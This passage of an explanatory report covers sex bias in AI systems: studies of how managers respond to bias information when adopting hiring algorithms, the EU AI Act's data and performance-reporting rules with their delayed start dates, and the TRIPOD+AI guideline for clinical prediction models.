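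Information about the human process had a larger effect than either essay. Managers who saw it recommended the software 0.65 standard deviations more strongly than those who did not. A warning about bias may therefore lead to better decisions if it compares the software with the human process. However, the cases were hypothetical, and only about half of the participants said they made, or might make, such decisions at work.

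In a later study, *Gender Representation and the Adoption of Hiring Algorithms* (2023), about 400 managers and executives built and evaluated hiring algorithms. They were half as likely to adopt an algorithm if it reduced the number of women hired. They did not respond in the same way to effects on the age or country of origin of the people hired.

This is evidence that people act on results broken down by sex when they see them. But a fall in the number of women hired does not prove that an algorithm is biased against women, since the previous process might have favoured them. A manager who rejects every algorithm that reduces the number of women hired could preserve a bias against men. The study also concerns whether managers adopt a finished system, not whether developers redesign it.

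### Rules that require the checks

Laws can require developers to check for bias regardless of what they know or believe about it. The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, sets rules for "high-risk" systems, which include many AI-based medical devices and software for screening job applicants. Under Article 10, developers must use data that are relevant and sufficiently representative of the people the system will be used on. They must also examine the data for biases that could endanger health or lead to illegal discrimination, and take steps to prevent or reduce them.

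The Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for these duties in fields such as hiring, and August 2027 for AI in products such as medical devices. EU lawmakers have since moved to postpone the dates to December 2027 and August 2028.

Rules about data might not catch the fault in the blood test, because its developers could have had representative data with correct labels. They would have found the gap only by comparing false negative rates between women and men. Article 13 of the Act covers this more directly by requiring the instructions for a high-risk system to describe, where appropriate, how well the system performs for specific groups of people.

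Medical journals have separate reporting standards. Under TRIPOD+AI, a 2024 guideline for studies of clinical prediction models, researchers should report performance for key groups of patients and describe any methods they used to address fairness. A journal can require authors to complete the guideline's checklist, but the guideline does not oblige companies to publish results for their products or correct gaps in performance between groups.

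No study appears to show that the EU's AI Act or a medical reporting guideline has reduced sex bias. The Act's requirements are too recent to have had measurable effects, and better reporting under a guideline would not by itself make a model more accurate for women or men. Researchers could compare performance gaps between women and men in similar products before and after a rule takes effect, but they would need results by sex for the older products, and many developers have never published them.
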